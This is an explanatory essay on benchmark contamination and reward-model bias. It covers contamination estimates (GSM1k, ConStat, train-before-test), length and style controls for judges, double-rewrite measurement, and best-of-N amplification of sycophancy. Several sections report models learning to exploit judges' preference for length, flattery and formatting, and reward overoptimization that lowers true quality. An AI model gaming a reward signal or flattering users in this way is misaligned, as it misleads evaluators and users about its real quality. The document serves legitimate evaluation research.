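Blocking internet access in the SWE-bench Pro reruns stopped models from looking up fixes, but it didn't stop them from reproducing fixes they had seen in training. Evaluators can't count on later training to remove this contamination either. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compares two copies of OLMo 2, a small open language model, only one of which had seen certain documents. After both copies went through the same further training, of the kind that turns a raw model into an assistant, about nine tenths of the measured trace of those documents remained. The trace is a faint statistical sign of exposure, not a higher test score.

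Closing the loophole would mean retraining the model without the test questions. That costs too much for large models, and outsiders rarely have the training data. Evaluators instead check how the model does on other questions, or give every model the same practice before the test.

### Scoring only the questions missing from the training data

A developer can search the training data for every test question and recalculate the score without the ones it finds. The search is the hard part because text matching misses paraphrased questions and datasets derived from the benchmark, as shown in earlier work summarised by *BAITBENCH* (2026). Recent searches therefore combine several methods. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a search that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning.

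Developers mostly use such searches to clean the training data. According to *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026), the team behind the open Tulu 3 models excluded any training dataset that overlapped with more than 2% of its test suite. If the search finds every copy, a dataset just under that limit can raise the average score by at most about two points, though several such datasets together could raise it more.

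When the questions are already in the training data, the clean subset gives an estimate of the inflation. Let f be the share of test questions found in the data, s_f the model's score on those, and s_r its score on the rest. The published score is f·s_f + (1 − f)·s_r, so dropping the found questions lowers it by

f(s_f − s_r).

The drop in score on clean questions equals the inflation only if the questions found in training data are as hard as the others, and often they aren't. Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, note that questions with well-known answers are both easier for models and more likely to appear in training data. Removing them leaves a clean subset that is harder than the full set, so the correction is too large. The correction can also be too small, because people like to discuss famous hard problems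 online, and removing those leaves an easier subset.

A second model that never saw the questions can help separate the effect of memorization from differences in difficulty. Suppose the search finds 20% of the questions, and the contaminated model scores 90% on those and 75% on the rest, the clean subset. Its published score is 78%, three points above its clean score. The second model scores 80% on the found questions and 70% on the rest, so the found questions are about 10 points easier. The first model would therefore have scored about 85% on them without having seen them, so contamination inflates its published score by 0.2 × 5, or about one point.

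Every model in a ranking has to answer the same questions, so an evaluator should drop any question that appeared in at least one model's training data. Scoring each model on its own clean subset would give some models an easier test.

### Removing 69% of a test without changing the order

Gupta and colleagues removed 68.9% of the 3,530 questions in ARC, a test of school science, and the ranking of 29 models barely changed. Kendall's tau was 0.951, so about 10 of the 406 pairs of models switched order. They also removed 43% of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and got a tau of 0.978.

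These results are good evidence that a ranking can survive many useless questions, but weak evidence that it can survive contamination. The filter flagged 64.4% of ARC as easy and only 3.45% as contaminated. It counted a question as easy if seven strong models all answered it correctly and with high confidence. Easy questions add the same amount to all seven scores, so removing them can't change the order of those models.

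The test for contamination has a similar limitation. Gupta and colleagues showed the seven models the answer choices without the question, and counted the question as contaminated if all seven still picked the right answer with high confidence. This filter removes questions that all seven may have memorised, which inflate their scores about equally. It keeps questions that only one model has memorised, which are much more likely to change the ranking.

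### Writing a fresh test

An evaluator can use new questions to check for contamination without searching anyone's training data. They write a second test in the same style, check that it is about as hard, and run every model on both. GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues paid people to write 1,205 more without help from a language model, and called the new set GSM1k (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024).

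GSM1k was built to match GSM8K in the estimated number of solution steps and the size of the answer. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two models trained only on pre-2021 data, which predates GSM8K, scored about the same on both sets.

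Of the 28 models that scored above 70% on GSM8K, some scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the scores of the leading models at the time hardly fell.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Place on GSM8K | Place on GSM1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4% | 90.0% | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | 3 | 2 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 12 | 20 |
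| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | 16 | 11 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 25 | 28 |

Across all 28 models, tau between the two rankings is about 0.83. Of the 378 pairs, 31 switched order, and eight of those involved Math-Shepherd. A score near 80% on 1,205 questions has a standard error of a little over one point, so many of the other switches could be due to chance. GPT-4o ranked first on both tests, but someone choosing a small model for maths could have been badly misled about Math-Shepherd.

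The leading models may have seen the GSM8K questions too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models were either trained on cleaner data or able enough to solve the problems anyway. They lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only model in its family with no sign of inflation, and its developer is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. In the terms used for exploited passes, q was close to 1 for the strongest models, so even heavy exposure would have added little to their scores.

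Signs that a model had seen GSM8K in training also predicted poorly how inflated its score was. Models that assigned a higher probability to the benchmark's text tended to drop more on the clean questions, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd assigned the text a fairly low probability and still dropped 7 points, perhaps because information about the solutions had leaked through the reward model used to train it. The Llemma models' scores hardly dropped, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

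The falls depend partly on the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues used different worked examples and a different answer format, Llama 3 8B Instruct fell by 2.3 points instead of 6.2, and DeepSeekMath 7B went from a gain of 3.1 points to a fall of 6.4. DeepSeekMath had scored only 18.7% on GSM8K with the first prompt, presumably because the marking software couldn't parse its answer format. Math-Shepherd fell by about 7 points with both prompts, which makes its result much more convincing.

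Fresh tests are expensive, and releasing one can contaminate every model trained afterwards. GSM1k cost about $180,000. Scale AI, the company that made it, kept it private but promised to release it by June 2025.

### Lower scores on the new ImageNet test

A model can score lower on a new test even if its old score was not inflated. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) studied ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost a decade to compare image-recognition models. Researchers who test repeatedly on the same photographs and keep whichever version scores best may end up with models that suit those particular images. To check for this, Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and period as the originals, and hired workers to select them under the original instructions.

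Every model did worse, mostly by 11 to 14 points, but the order hardly changed. The leader fell to third and the fourth-placed model rose to first, though both scored 72.2% on the new images. None of the other models whose ranks appear in the main results moved by more than one place out of more than 60.

Recht and colleagues divide the fall into three parts:

fall = inflation from reuse + difference in difficulty + chance.

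With 10,000 images, chance accounts for at most about one percentage point. To see how much difficulty mattered, they made two more test sets from the same pool of photographs. The sets differed in how many workers had agreed that an image showed the object in question.

| Choice of images | Average share of workers who selected them | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
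| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Selected most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

An analyst who treated the fall as inflation would have estimated the inflation at nearly 12 points with the first set and below zero with the third. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder, but they could not rule out that every model's score was inflated by the same amount, which would have left the order unchanged.

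In the same year, Roelofs and colleagues examined repeated use directly in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. They studied more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a website where entrants can check their models against a public test set throughout a contest while a hidden set decides the final result. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the public set. This is reassuring about repeated use, but entrants saw only their scores on the public set, whereas a language model trained on a leaked test may have seen the answers.

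### Comparing a model's fall with other models' falls

The difference in two models' inflation determines whether they switch places. It would equal the difference between their drops in score if the new test were harder by the same amount for both, but a harder test usually affects weak and strong models differently. On CIFAR-10, another image test that Recht and colleagues remade, the best model dropped by 2.9 points and the weakest by 12.5. The models' old and new scores lay close to one straight line, so there was no reason to think the weakest had gained most from reuse.

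Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, turn this idea into a statistical test. They use "contamination" to mean the inflation itself, whatever caused it. The method needs an old test, a new one, and a set of reference models, of which they used about 20. It sorts the reference models' scores on each test and pairs the lowest with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. A smooth curve H through these pairs converts a score on the new test into the score to expect on the old one. In symbols,

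H(x) = F_old⁻¹(F_new(x)),

where F gives the share of reference models that score at or below a given level. The estimated inflation of model M is then

δ = S_old(M) − H(S_new(M)).

In their example, a model scores 60% on the new test. Reference models with that score get about 37% on the old test, which is harder. This model gets 72% on the old test, so δ is 35 points. Repeating the calculation with random samples of the questions and the reference models gives a margin of error.

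To check the method, Dekoninck and colleagues contaminated models by training them on half of a benchmark. The true inflation was the difference between a model's scores on that half and on the other half. The method's estimates tracked this difference closely (r² = 0.94), and its test detected 98% of the contaminated models. Methods that look for signs that a model memorized the questions detected at most 71%, even with their settings tuned on questions known to be clean.

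Inflation was uneven across public models. Mistral 7B scored only 39% on GSM8K, and an estimated 8.3 points of that came from inflation. Yi-34B gained about 6 points on ARC and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The top three models of their size on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, each gained about 9 points on GSM8K. Selection may be one reason, since the leaderboard had thousands of entrants and many developers chose settings based on benchmark scores.

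The size of these effects is less certain. Mistral 7B scored only 2.7 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, a drop that was a third of the ConStat estimate and not statistically significant. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the new questions for ConStat, while people wrote GSM1k. If Mistral 7B led a clean rival by 5 points on GSM8K, subtracting the ConStat estimate would reverse their order, but subtracting the GSM1k estimate wouldn't.

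An unsuitable reference test can also produce a large false result. Microsoft's Phi-2 appeared to have gained 36 points on GSM8K when Dekoninck and colleagues compared it with MathQA, a multiple-choice test that didn't let the model write out its reasoning. They suspect the format explains the result. On GSM1k, which has the same format as GSM8K, Phi-2's score fell by 6 points.

If the reference models' scores are also inflated, ConStat measures only how much more inflated the tested model's score is. This is a problem when comparing scores with a fixed cutoff, but much less of one when ranking models.

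All of these estimates are for models from 2024 or earlier. They are useful evidence about the methods, but a buyer can't use them to identify which of today's models have inflated scores. By June 2024, GSM8K was also much less useful for separating the best models, because the top reported scores were above 95%.

### Rewriting the old questions

Rewriting questions automatically is much cheaper than commissioning new ones. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 ways of rewriting them, using ten models and five benchmarks. They chose models that passed three checks for existing contamination, then deliberately contaminated them by training them on the test questions. In the mild version, they mixed the questions with 20,000 unrelated examples and trained each model on the mixture once. In the intensive version, they trained each model on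 the test questions alone, three times over.

Sun and colleagues judged each rewrite by two measures:

- Fidelity is the share of questions on which the clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the rewrite.
- Resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which the model gets the same result before and after contamination.

A good rewrite needs both fidelity and resistance. One is possible without the other, since a rewrite that changes nothing has perfect fidelity and a test on an unrelated subject could have high resistance. The results for MMLU show that it is difficult to achieve both.

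| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.855 |
| Six rewrites combined | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New questions testing recall of related facts | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.965 |

Replacing words with synonyms barely helped, because a model that has memorised an answer can usually still recognise the question. None of the 16 methods meant to preserve a question's meaning significantly improved resistance to contamination on all five benchmarks. However, translation into Chinese raised resistance from 0.71 to 0.97 on questions about invented people and events, where a model has little to rely on except memory.

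The four methods that changed the questions' meaning resisted contamination well but produced a different test. One turned a question about the products of a simple chemical reaction into a request to compare that reaction with others of the same type. Even a rewrite meant to keep the meaning could introduce an error, as when one added "in the United States" to a question about the voting age and made the official answer incorrect.

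ConStat gives a rough idea of how much inflation a reworded test can miss. For the deliberately contaminated GSM8K models that the reworded questions exposed, entirely new questions gave an inflation estimate 2.28 times as large on average. The reworded test did not detect the models that had trained on reworded questions, or those that had seen the test only once, which is closer to accidental contamination.

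However, fidelity is a stricter requirement than a ranking needs. GSM1k doesn't match GSM8K question by question, but it is still a good check on the order of models. Low resistance can also partly reflect real learning, since training on maths problems and their solutions may improve a model's maths. Sun and colleagues give strong reasons not to trust a reworded test as a clean comparison, but they did not measure how often such a test would rank models in the wrong order.

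### Giving every model the same practice

A model can gain an advantage by training on questions similar to those in a test, even if it never sees the test questions themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They don't regard it as cheating, but it can still mislead people about which model is better at other tasks. Their remedy is to train every model on the same large set of practice questions before the test.

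They applied this to 56 models that had not yet had any training as assistants. For MMLU, each model practised on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K on about 600,000 maths problems. To compare models trained before and after November 2023, they fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in training, c is the point at which scores start to rise above the guessing rate r, and α is how fast they rise after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power.

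| | Lead of newer models before practice | Lead after practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |

Neither lead after practice was statistically significant. Some model families that had looked clearly better than others also lost their advantage.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then tried to create the same advantage by giving some older models practice and comparing them with the unpractised originals. The practised versions led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, and the lead shrank to 0.6 points on both once every model had practised. Newer models had no significant lead on ARC and HellaSwag in their usual form, but gained one when the questions were presented in the style of MMLU. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from skill with multiple-choice questions, not from memorised answers.

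Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt extended the experiment to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025). For each benchmark, they trained every model on the benchmark's practice questions, kept the version that did best on a separate validation set, and ranked the models on the test. The average tau between two benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and tau rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks ordered 24% of model pairs differently on average before the training and 12% after.

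Agreement alone doesn't prove that the new rankings are right, because practice could remove real differences between models along with unfair ones. As a partial check, Zhang and colleagues ranked the models by how well they predicted documents written in 2025, after every model in the study had been released. Average agreement between that ranking and the benchmark rankings rose from 0.48 to 0.74 when the models practised first. But after practice, a single factor closely related to computing power explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%. Scores after equal practice may therefore reveal little about a model beyond how much computing went into it.

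A company that plans to train a model further on its own data should care about the ranking after practice, which the public leaderboard LM-Harmony now provides. A company that will use the model as it comes may prefer the ordinary ranking, because the company benefits from skill the model has already gained from practice.

The practice material also has to suit the test. The usual practice set for MMLU is mainly reading comprehension, while MMLU tests general knowledge. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) explains that different practice sets can give substantially different results on reasoning tests, and proposes a method that needs no practice set. The method first trains the model on a single example to teach the format, then rewards it on the test questions for giving the answer that most of its attempts agree on. Erkan proposes a lighter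 approach that leaves the model unchanged and trains only ten small vectors placed in front of each question. This can help a model that can produce the right answer but would lose the mark for writing it in the wrong format.

Equal practice could also give developers less reason to train for the test. *Leaderboard Incentives* models the competition between developers as a game. Under current benchmarks, the game has no stable outcome, because some developer can always gain by changing strategy. With equal practice, and under mild conditions, it has exactly one stable outcome, which ranks models by their underlying quality.

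Giving every model equal practice does not remove answers that a model has already memorised, so an evaluator who suspects that the test questions leaked also needs new questions.

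## Estimating the effect of length, style and flattery on reward models and judges

An evaluator can count the passes that depended on a leaked answer, because the answer either appears in a transcript or doesn't. The effects of length, formatting and flattery are harder to measure because every answer has some length and tone, and a judge may have good reasons to prefer a longer answer. Analysts have to estimate how many points such a feature adds when the quality of the answer stays the same.

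A correlation between length and score isn't enough to show that a reward model is biased towards length, because longer answers may also be correct more often. Suppose a reward model gives one point to every correct answer and zero to every wrong one, regardless of length. If 80% of the long answers and 50% of the short ones are correct, the long answers will score 0.3 points higher on average, and the reward model will look biased even though it isn't.

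### Adjusting for length by regression

AlpacaEval scores a model by its win rate against a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, with a judge model comparing their answers to 805 instructions. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo scored 22.9% against its own standard answers when they told it to be concise, and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. Three weaker models that gave detailed answers scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo did when told to be concise.

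To correct for this, they fitted a formula to the judge's past decisions:

P(judge prefers the entrant) = logistic(M + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + I)

The logistic function is the S-shaped curve of the Bradley-Terry model. M is the entrant's general advantage over the baseline, I adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction, and φ measures how strongly length affects the result. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero and calculated the entrant's resulting win rate. The baseline model's range shrank to 41.9%–51.6%.

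| Entrant | Answer length relative to baseline | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 56% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 20 |
| Mistral Large | 66% | 21.4% | 32.7% | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68% | 29.0% | 40.4% | 5 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM, best of 16 | 128% | 34.9% | 30.0% | −8 |
| Guanaco 13B | 87% | 3.5% | 3.0% | −12 |

Guanaco lost 12 places although its win rate barely changed, because the models around it gained more. Several of the models that lost the most were open models trained with reward models, which fits the suspicion that they had learned to exploit the judge's bias toward longer answers.

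The correction also brought the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, raising the rank correlation across 38 models from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07). This is some evidence that the judge model favored length more than human voters did. The closer match can't show that the corrected ranking reflects quality, since the voters favor long answers too.

The correction can itself become a loophole. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a set of GPT-4 answers to a few characters, leaving intact only good ones about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the losses to shortness and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%. Even without such tricks, the score depends somewhat on length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the answer length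 its developers asked for.

### Style control in the arena

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applies the same idea to human votes on Chatbot Arena. It adds four style terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, for length and for the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. With length alone, the log-odds that A beats B become

θ_A − θ_B + γz, where z = (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B), rescaled.

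Dividing the difference in length by the total length makes it proportional, so a gap of 20 tokens (word fragments) counts for little between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but for much more between answers of 20 and 40.

With all four terms in the formula, γ was 0.249 for length and at most 0.031 for the others. If the rescaling makes one unit of z a standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win an otherwise even contest 56% of the time. That advantage equals about 43 Elo points, and neighbouring models on a leaderboard are often only a few points apart.

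| Model | Published rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

A buyer who wanted the top model in August 2024 could have ignored style, but one choosing between Grok-2 mini and Claude 3 Opus needed to account for it. The table also shows that the size of a coefficient is a poor guide to how far a model moves in the ranking. Length had by far the largest coefficient, but controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus up two places, while controlling for formatting alone moved it up eight. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so when length is left out of the formula, the list coefficient absorbs part of length's effect and rises from 0.031 to 0.111.

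### When style is part of quality

Longer answers are sometimes better. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The regression can't separate that benefit from voters' liking for length. Suppose each unit of extra length adds b to the log-odds because voters like length, and k because longer answers really are better. The fitted coefficient is then

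γ = b + k.

Style control subtracts all of γz from a model's advantage, but only bz of that is inflation. If γ is 0.25 and k is 0.15, 60% of the adjustment removes real quality.

If neither b nor k is negative, the published ranking and the style-controlled ranking are the two extremes. The published ranking counts the whole effect of length as quality and the controlled ranking counts none of it, much as counting exploited passes as successes or as failures sets q to one or zero. An analyst can subtract a quarter, a half and three quarters of γz to see where the order changes. If two models keep their order throughout, the analyst can rank them without knowing b.

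Scores may favour a feature partly because it tends to accompany better answers. Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and emotional tone to the arena's controls in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, and Arena warns that positive answers may also be better ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier findings that part of the correlation between length and reward reflects real content. It also cites findings that reward levels off beyond roughly 100 tokens, so a straight-line correction would penalise very long answers too heavily.

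### Rewriting an answer twice

An analyst with access to the reward model can run an experiment instead. They rewrite an answer to change one feature, score both versions and take the difference. But a language model asked to do the rewriting usually changes other features too.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) use film reviews in *RATE* to show that asking a language model to change one feature of a text can change others too. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make those reviews begin with a consonant. One review with typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed its opening but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two scores would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers a review's score by two points.

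Reber and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to rewrite the new version so that it began with a vowel again. It scored −5.6, the same as the first rewrite. Both rewrites have clean spelling, so comparing them isolates the opening letter, which had no effect. For an answer that originally has the feature, the estimate is

effect = R(feature removed, then restored) − R(feature removed),

where R is the reward. If the original lacks the feature, the rewriter adds it and then removes it. Averaging over many answers gives the average effect.

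This works under two assumptions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so it has to fix typos as often when adding the feature as when removing it. Their effect on the reward must also add to the feature's effect without changing it. As Reber and colleagues added more typos in the vowel test, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero, while the single-rewrite and plain-comparison estimates moved further from zero.

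On several leading reward models of 2024, the plain comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, but a smaller one for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the reported bias towards length may come mainly from poor measurement. A reward model designed to remove length bias had improved less than the plain comparison implied, and may have started to penalise complexity.

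Eight randomly chosen answers in their appendix show how much the second rewrite can matter. The average length effect is 0.019 in the reward model's units between each original and its first rewrite, but 0.002 between the two rewrites. Most of the apparent length effect in this small sample came from tidying up messy forum posts.

The experiment measures the effect of whatever the rewriter does when told to make an answer longer, which might be adding useful detail or adding padding. These deserve different treatment. Some texts also have no sensible counterpart with the attribute changed. When Reber and colleagues asked for a negative version of a neutral question about folding clothes, they got a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". For both reasons, someone has to read a sample of the rewrites.

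### Comparing the effect with what people prefer

A reward model's preference for lists is a flaw only if lists don't help the reader. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) checked this by showing people the same rewritten pairs the model judged. For each of five features, they used the double-rewrite method to exaggerate that feature in answers to 100 questions. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the model's.

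The models chose the version with more list formatting in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier one in 60.1%. But reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of the formatting pairs, the lowest figure for any feature, because people liked the lists too. Disagreement was 39.4% across all features and above 50% for jargon and for vagueness (many broad claims with little detail). List formatting therefore needed fixing least, but an analyst who looked only at how often the models chose the exaggerated version would have tried to fix it first.

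Reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did overall, but their choices differed from people's on 40.6% of individual pairs. Language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. With 100 pairs per feature, each rate has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, which is too small to explain the gap between the judges and people.

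Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of these preferences to the training data. When only one of two answers used a structured format, the human labellers chose it 65.5% of the time. Human preference is an imperfect measure of quality, because people can enjoy flattery that doesn't help them. For factual questions, a known correct answer is a better standard.

### Reward models in 2026

Recent measurements on questions with known answers show that biases can change direction between generations of reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the top model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each school maths problem in the test had one wrong answer and two correct ones, a short one averaging 171 words and a long one averaging 477. A reward model with no length bias should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally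 often at either length.

An older model favoured the long answers. Several newer ones favoured the short answers, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one, apparently because their developers had tried to remove length bias. Subtracting a standard length bonus from the newer models' scores would make their rankings worse. However, the long answers were each produced by a single rewrite, so some of the penalty may come from other changes the rewriter introduced.

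All five models also penalised hedging. When the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. They also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested reward models for flattery in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 answers to each question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. An average over all the questions would hide this, because the reward models scored the corrections higher on most of them.

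Written rules against sycophancy don't necessarily stop a reward model from rewarding it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to judgments that a language model made under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The reward model still gave sycophancy a positive weight, which its developers could see because each criterion had its own weight. Penalising sycophancy made the trained models less sensitive to users' opinions.

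### From an effect to wrongly ordered pairs

To find out what a bias does to a ranking, the analyst has to compare it with the differences in quality. Take random pairs of answers, or of entrants. Let D be the difference in quality within a pair and B the difference in bias, and suppose both follow independent normal distributions centred on zero, with standard deviations s and t. The score puts the pair in the wrong order when D + B and D have opposite signs. This happens with probability

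arctan(t/s) / π.

A plot with D/s on the horizontal axis and B/t on the vertical shows why. Each point is a pair, and the points spread equally in every direction. The wrongly ordered pairs fill two opposite wedges beside the vertical axis, each with an angle of arctan(t/s) radians, so they make up arctan(t/s)/π of all pairs.

| t/s | Pairs in the wrong order | Expected Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
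| 0.1 | 3.2% | 0.94 |
| 0.2 | 6.3% | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 14.8% | 0.70 |
| 1.0 | 25.0% | 0.50 |

The reversed pairs are mostly close in quality. When t = 0.2s, they differ by about 0.12s on average, compared with 0.80s for all pairs.

A rewriting experiment gives the average effect of a feature, which the analyst can convert into t. If a share p of answers have the feature and it adds δ points, then

t = δ√(2p(1 − p)).

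t is zero when every answer has the feature or none does, and greatest when half do. The formula for t is exact, but the reversal rate calculated from t is only approximate, because bias from a feature that is either present or absent doesn't follow a normal distribution. With p = 0.5 and t = 0.2s, the approximation gives 6.3%, while the exact rate is 5.6%.

The analyst also needs s, the spread in true quality, in the same units as the bias. This requires an independent measure of quality, such as human marks, because the spread of the rewards already includes the bias. The value of s also depends on what is being compared. Answers from one strong model to an easy question may all be about equally good, so a bias could decide which of them wins even if it hardly affects a leaderboard of very different models.

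### Why a small effect can grow under selection and training

Best-of-N sampling keeps only the top-scoring answer, so it amplifies any feature that is more common among high-scoring answers. Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula for the change in how often a feature g appears:

change = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

where U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than this one, and Cov is the covariance. As N grows, U^(N−1) is close to zero except for the very best-scoring answers, so the result depends more and more on the top of the distribution.

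Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, flattery is unrelated to quality, and it raises the reward by 0.4 standard deviations of answer quality. This is the case above with t = 0.2s.

| Answers generated (N) | Chosen answers that flatter |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 16 | 67% |
| 100 | 73% |

At N = 100, the average quality of the chosen answers is about 2.46 standard deviations above the model's average, compared with 2.51 when the reward model has no bias. A developer could ignore the loophole if they care only about the answers' other qualities, but it is a growing problem if they regard flattery as harmful.

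Shapira and colleagues tested whether measurements taken beforehand predict this drift. Increasing N made the chosen answers more sycophantic on questions where agreement had the higher average reward, and less sycophantic on the others. But the average can mislead under stronger selection, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards may be enough to reverse the direction of the drift.

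Optimizing answers for a reward model's score can also lower their quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this with a large "gold" reward model as an artificial standard of quality, because human labels were too expensive. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then either selected answers that scored well on a proxy or trained a model to produce them. The gold score rose at first, then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

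They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which indicates how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), after which choosing from more answers makes the result worse. Gao and colleagues found the formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt and confirmed it with 60,000.

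The fall in the gold score means that the proxies' errors were worse among high-scoring answers than independent, normally distributed noise would produce. If the proxy were the gold score plus such noise, the expected gold score would always rise with the proxy score, by a fraction s²/(s² + t²) of each gain, or 96% when t = 0.2s. The arctan formula describes a ranking before anyone optimizes for it, and can't predict where the gold score will peak.

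These experiments used GPT-3 models, but the pattern has since been useful for planning. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias extended the approach to account for the amount of preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and their formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in results. Correcting one known bias may not prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on preference pairs and found that a length correction didn't stop overoptimization and may have made it worse.

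### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after GPT-5.1 launched, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The bias didn't look alarming at the time, but it grew in later models.

The best clue was that goblin mentions were concentrated in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response with that personality as without it. OpenAI then compared outputs from the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score outputs with those words higher, doing so in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

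Comparing outputs from the same task rules out differences between tasks, but outputs that mention goblins may also be playful in other ways that the reward was supposed to favour. Replacing the goblins with ordinary words and rescoring the answers would have isolated their effect. OpenAI doesn't report the average difference in score, so its account doesn't show whether the bias was large from the start or small and amplified by training.

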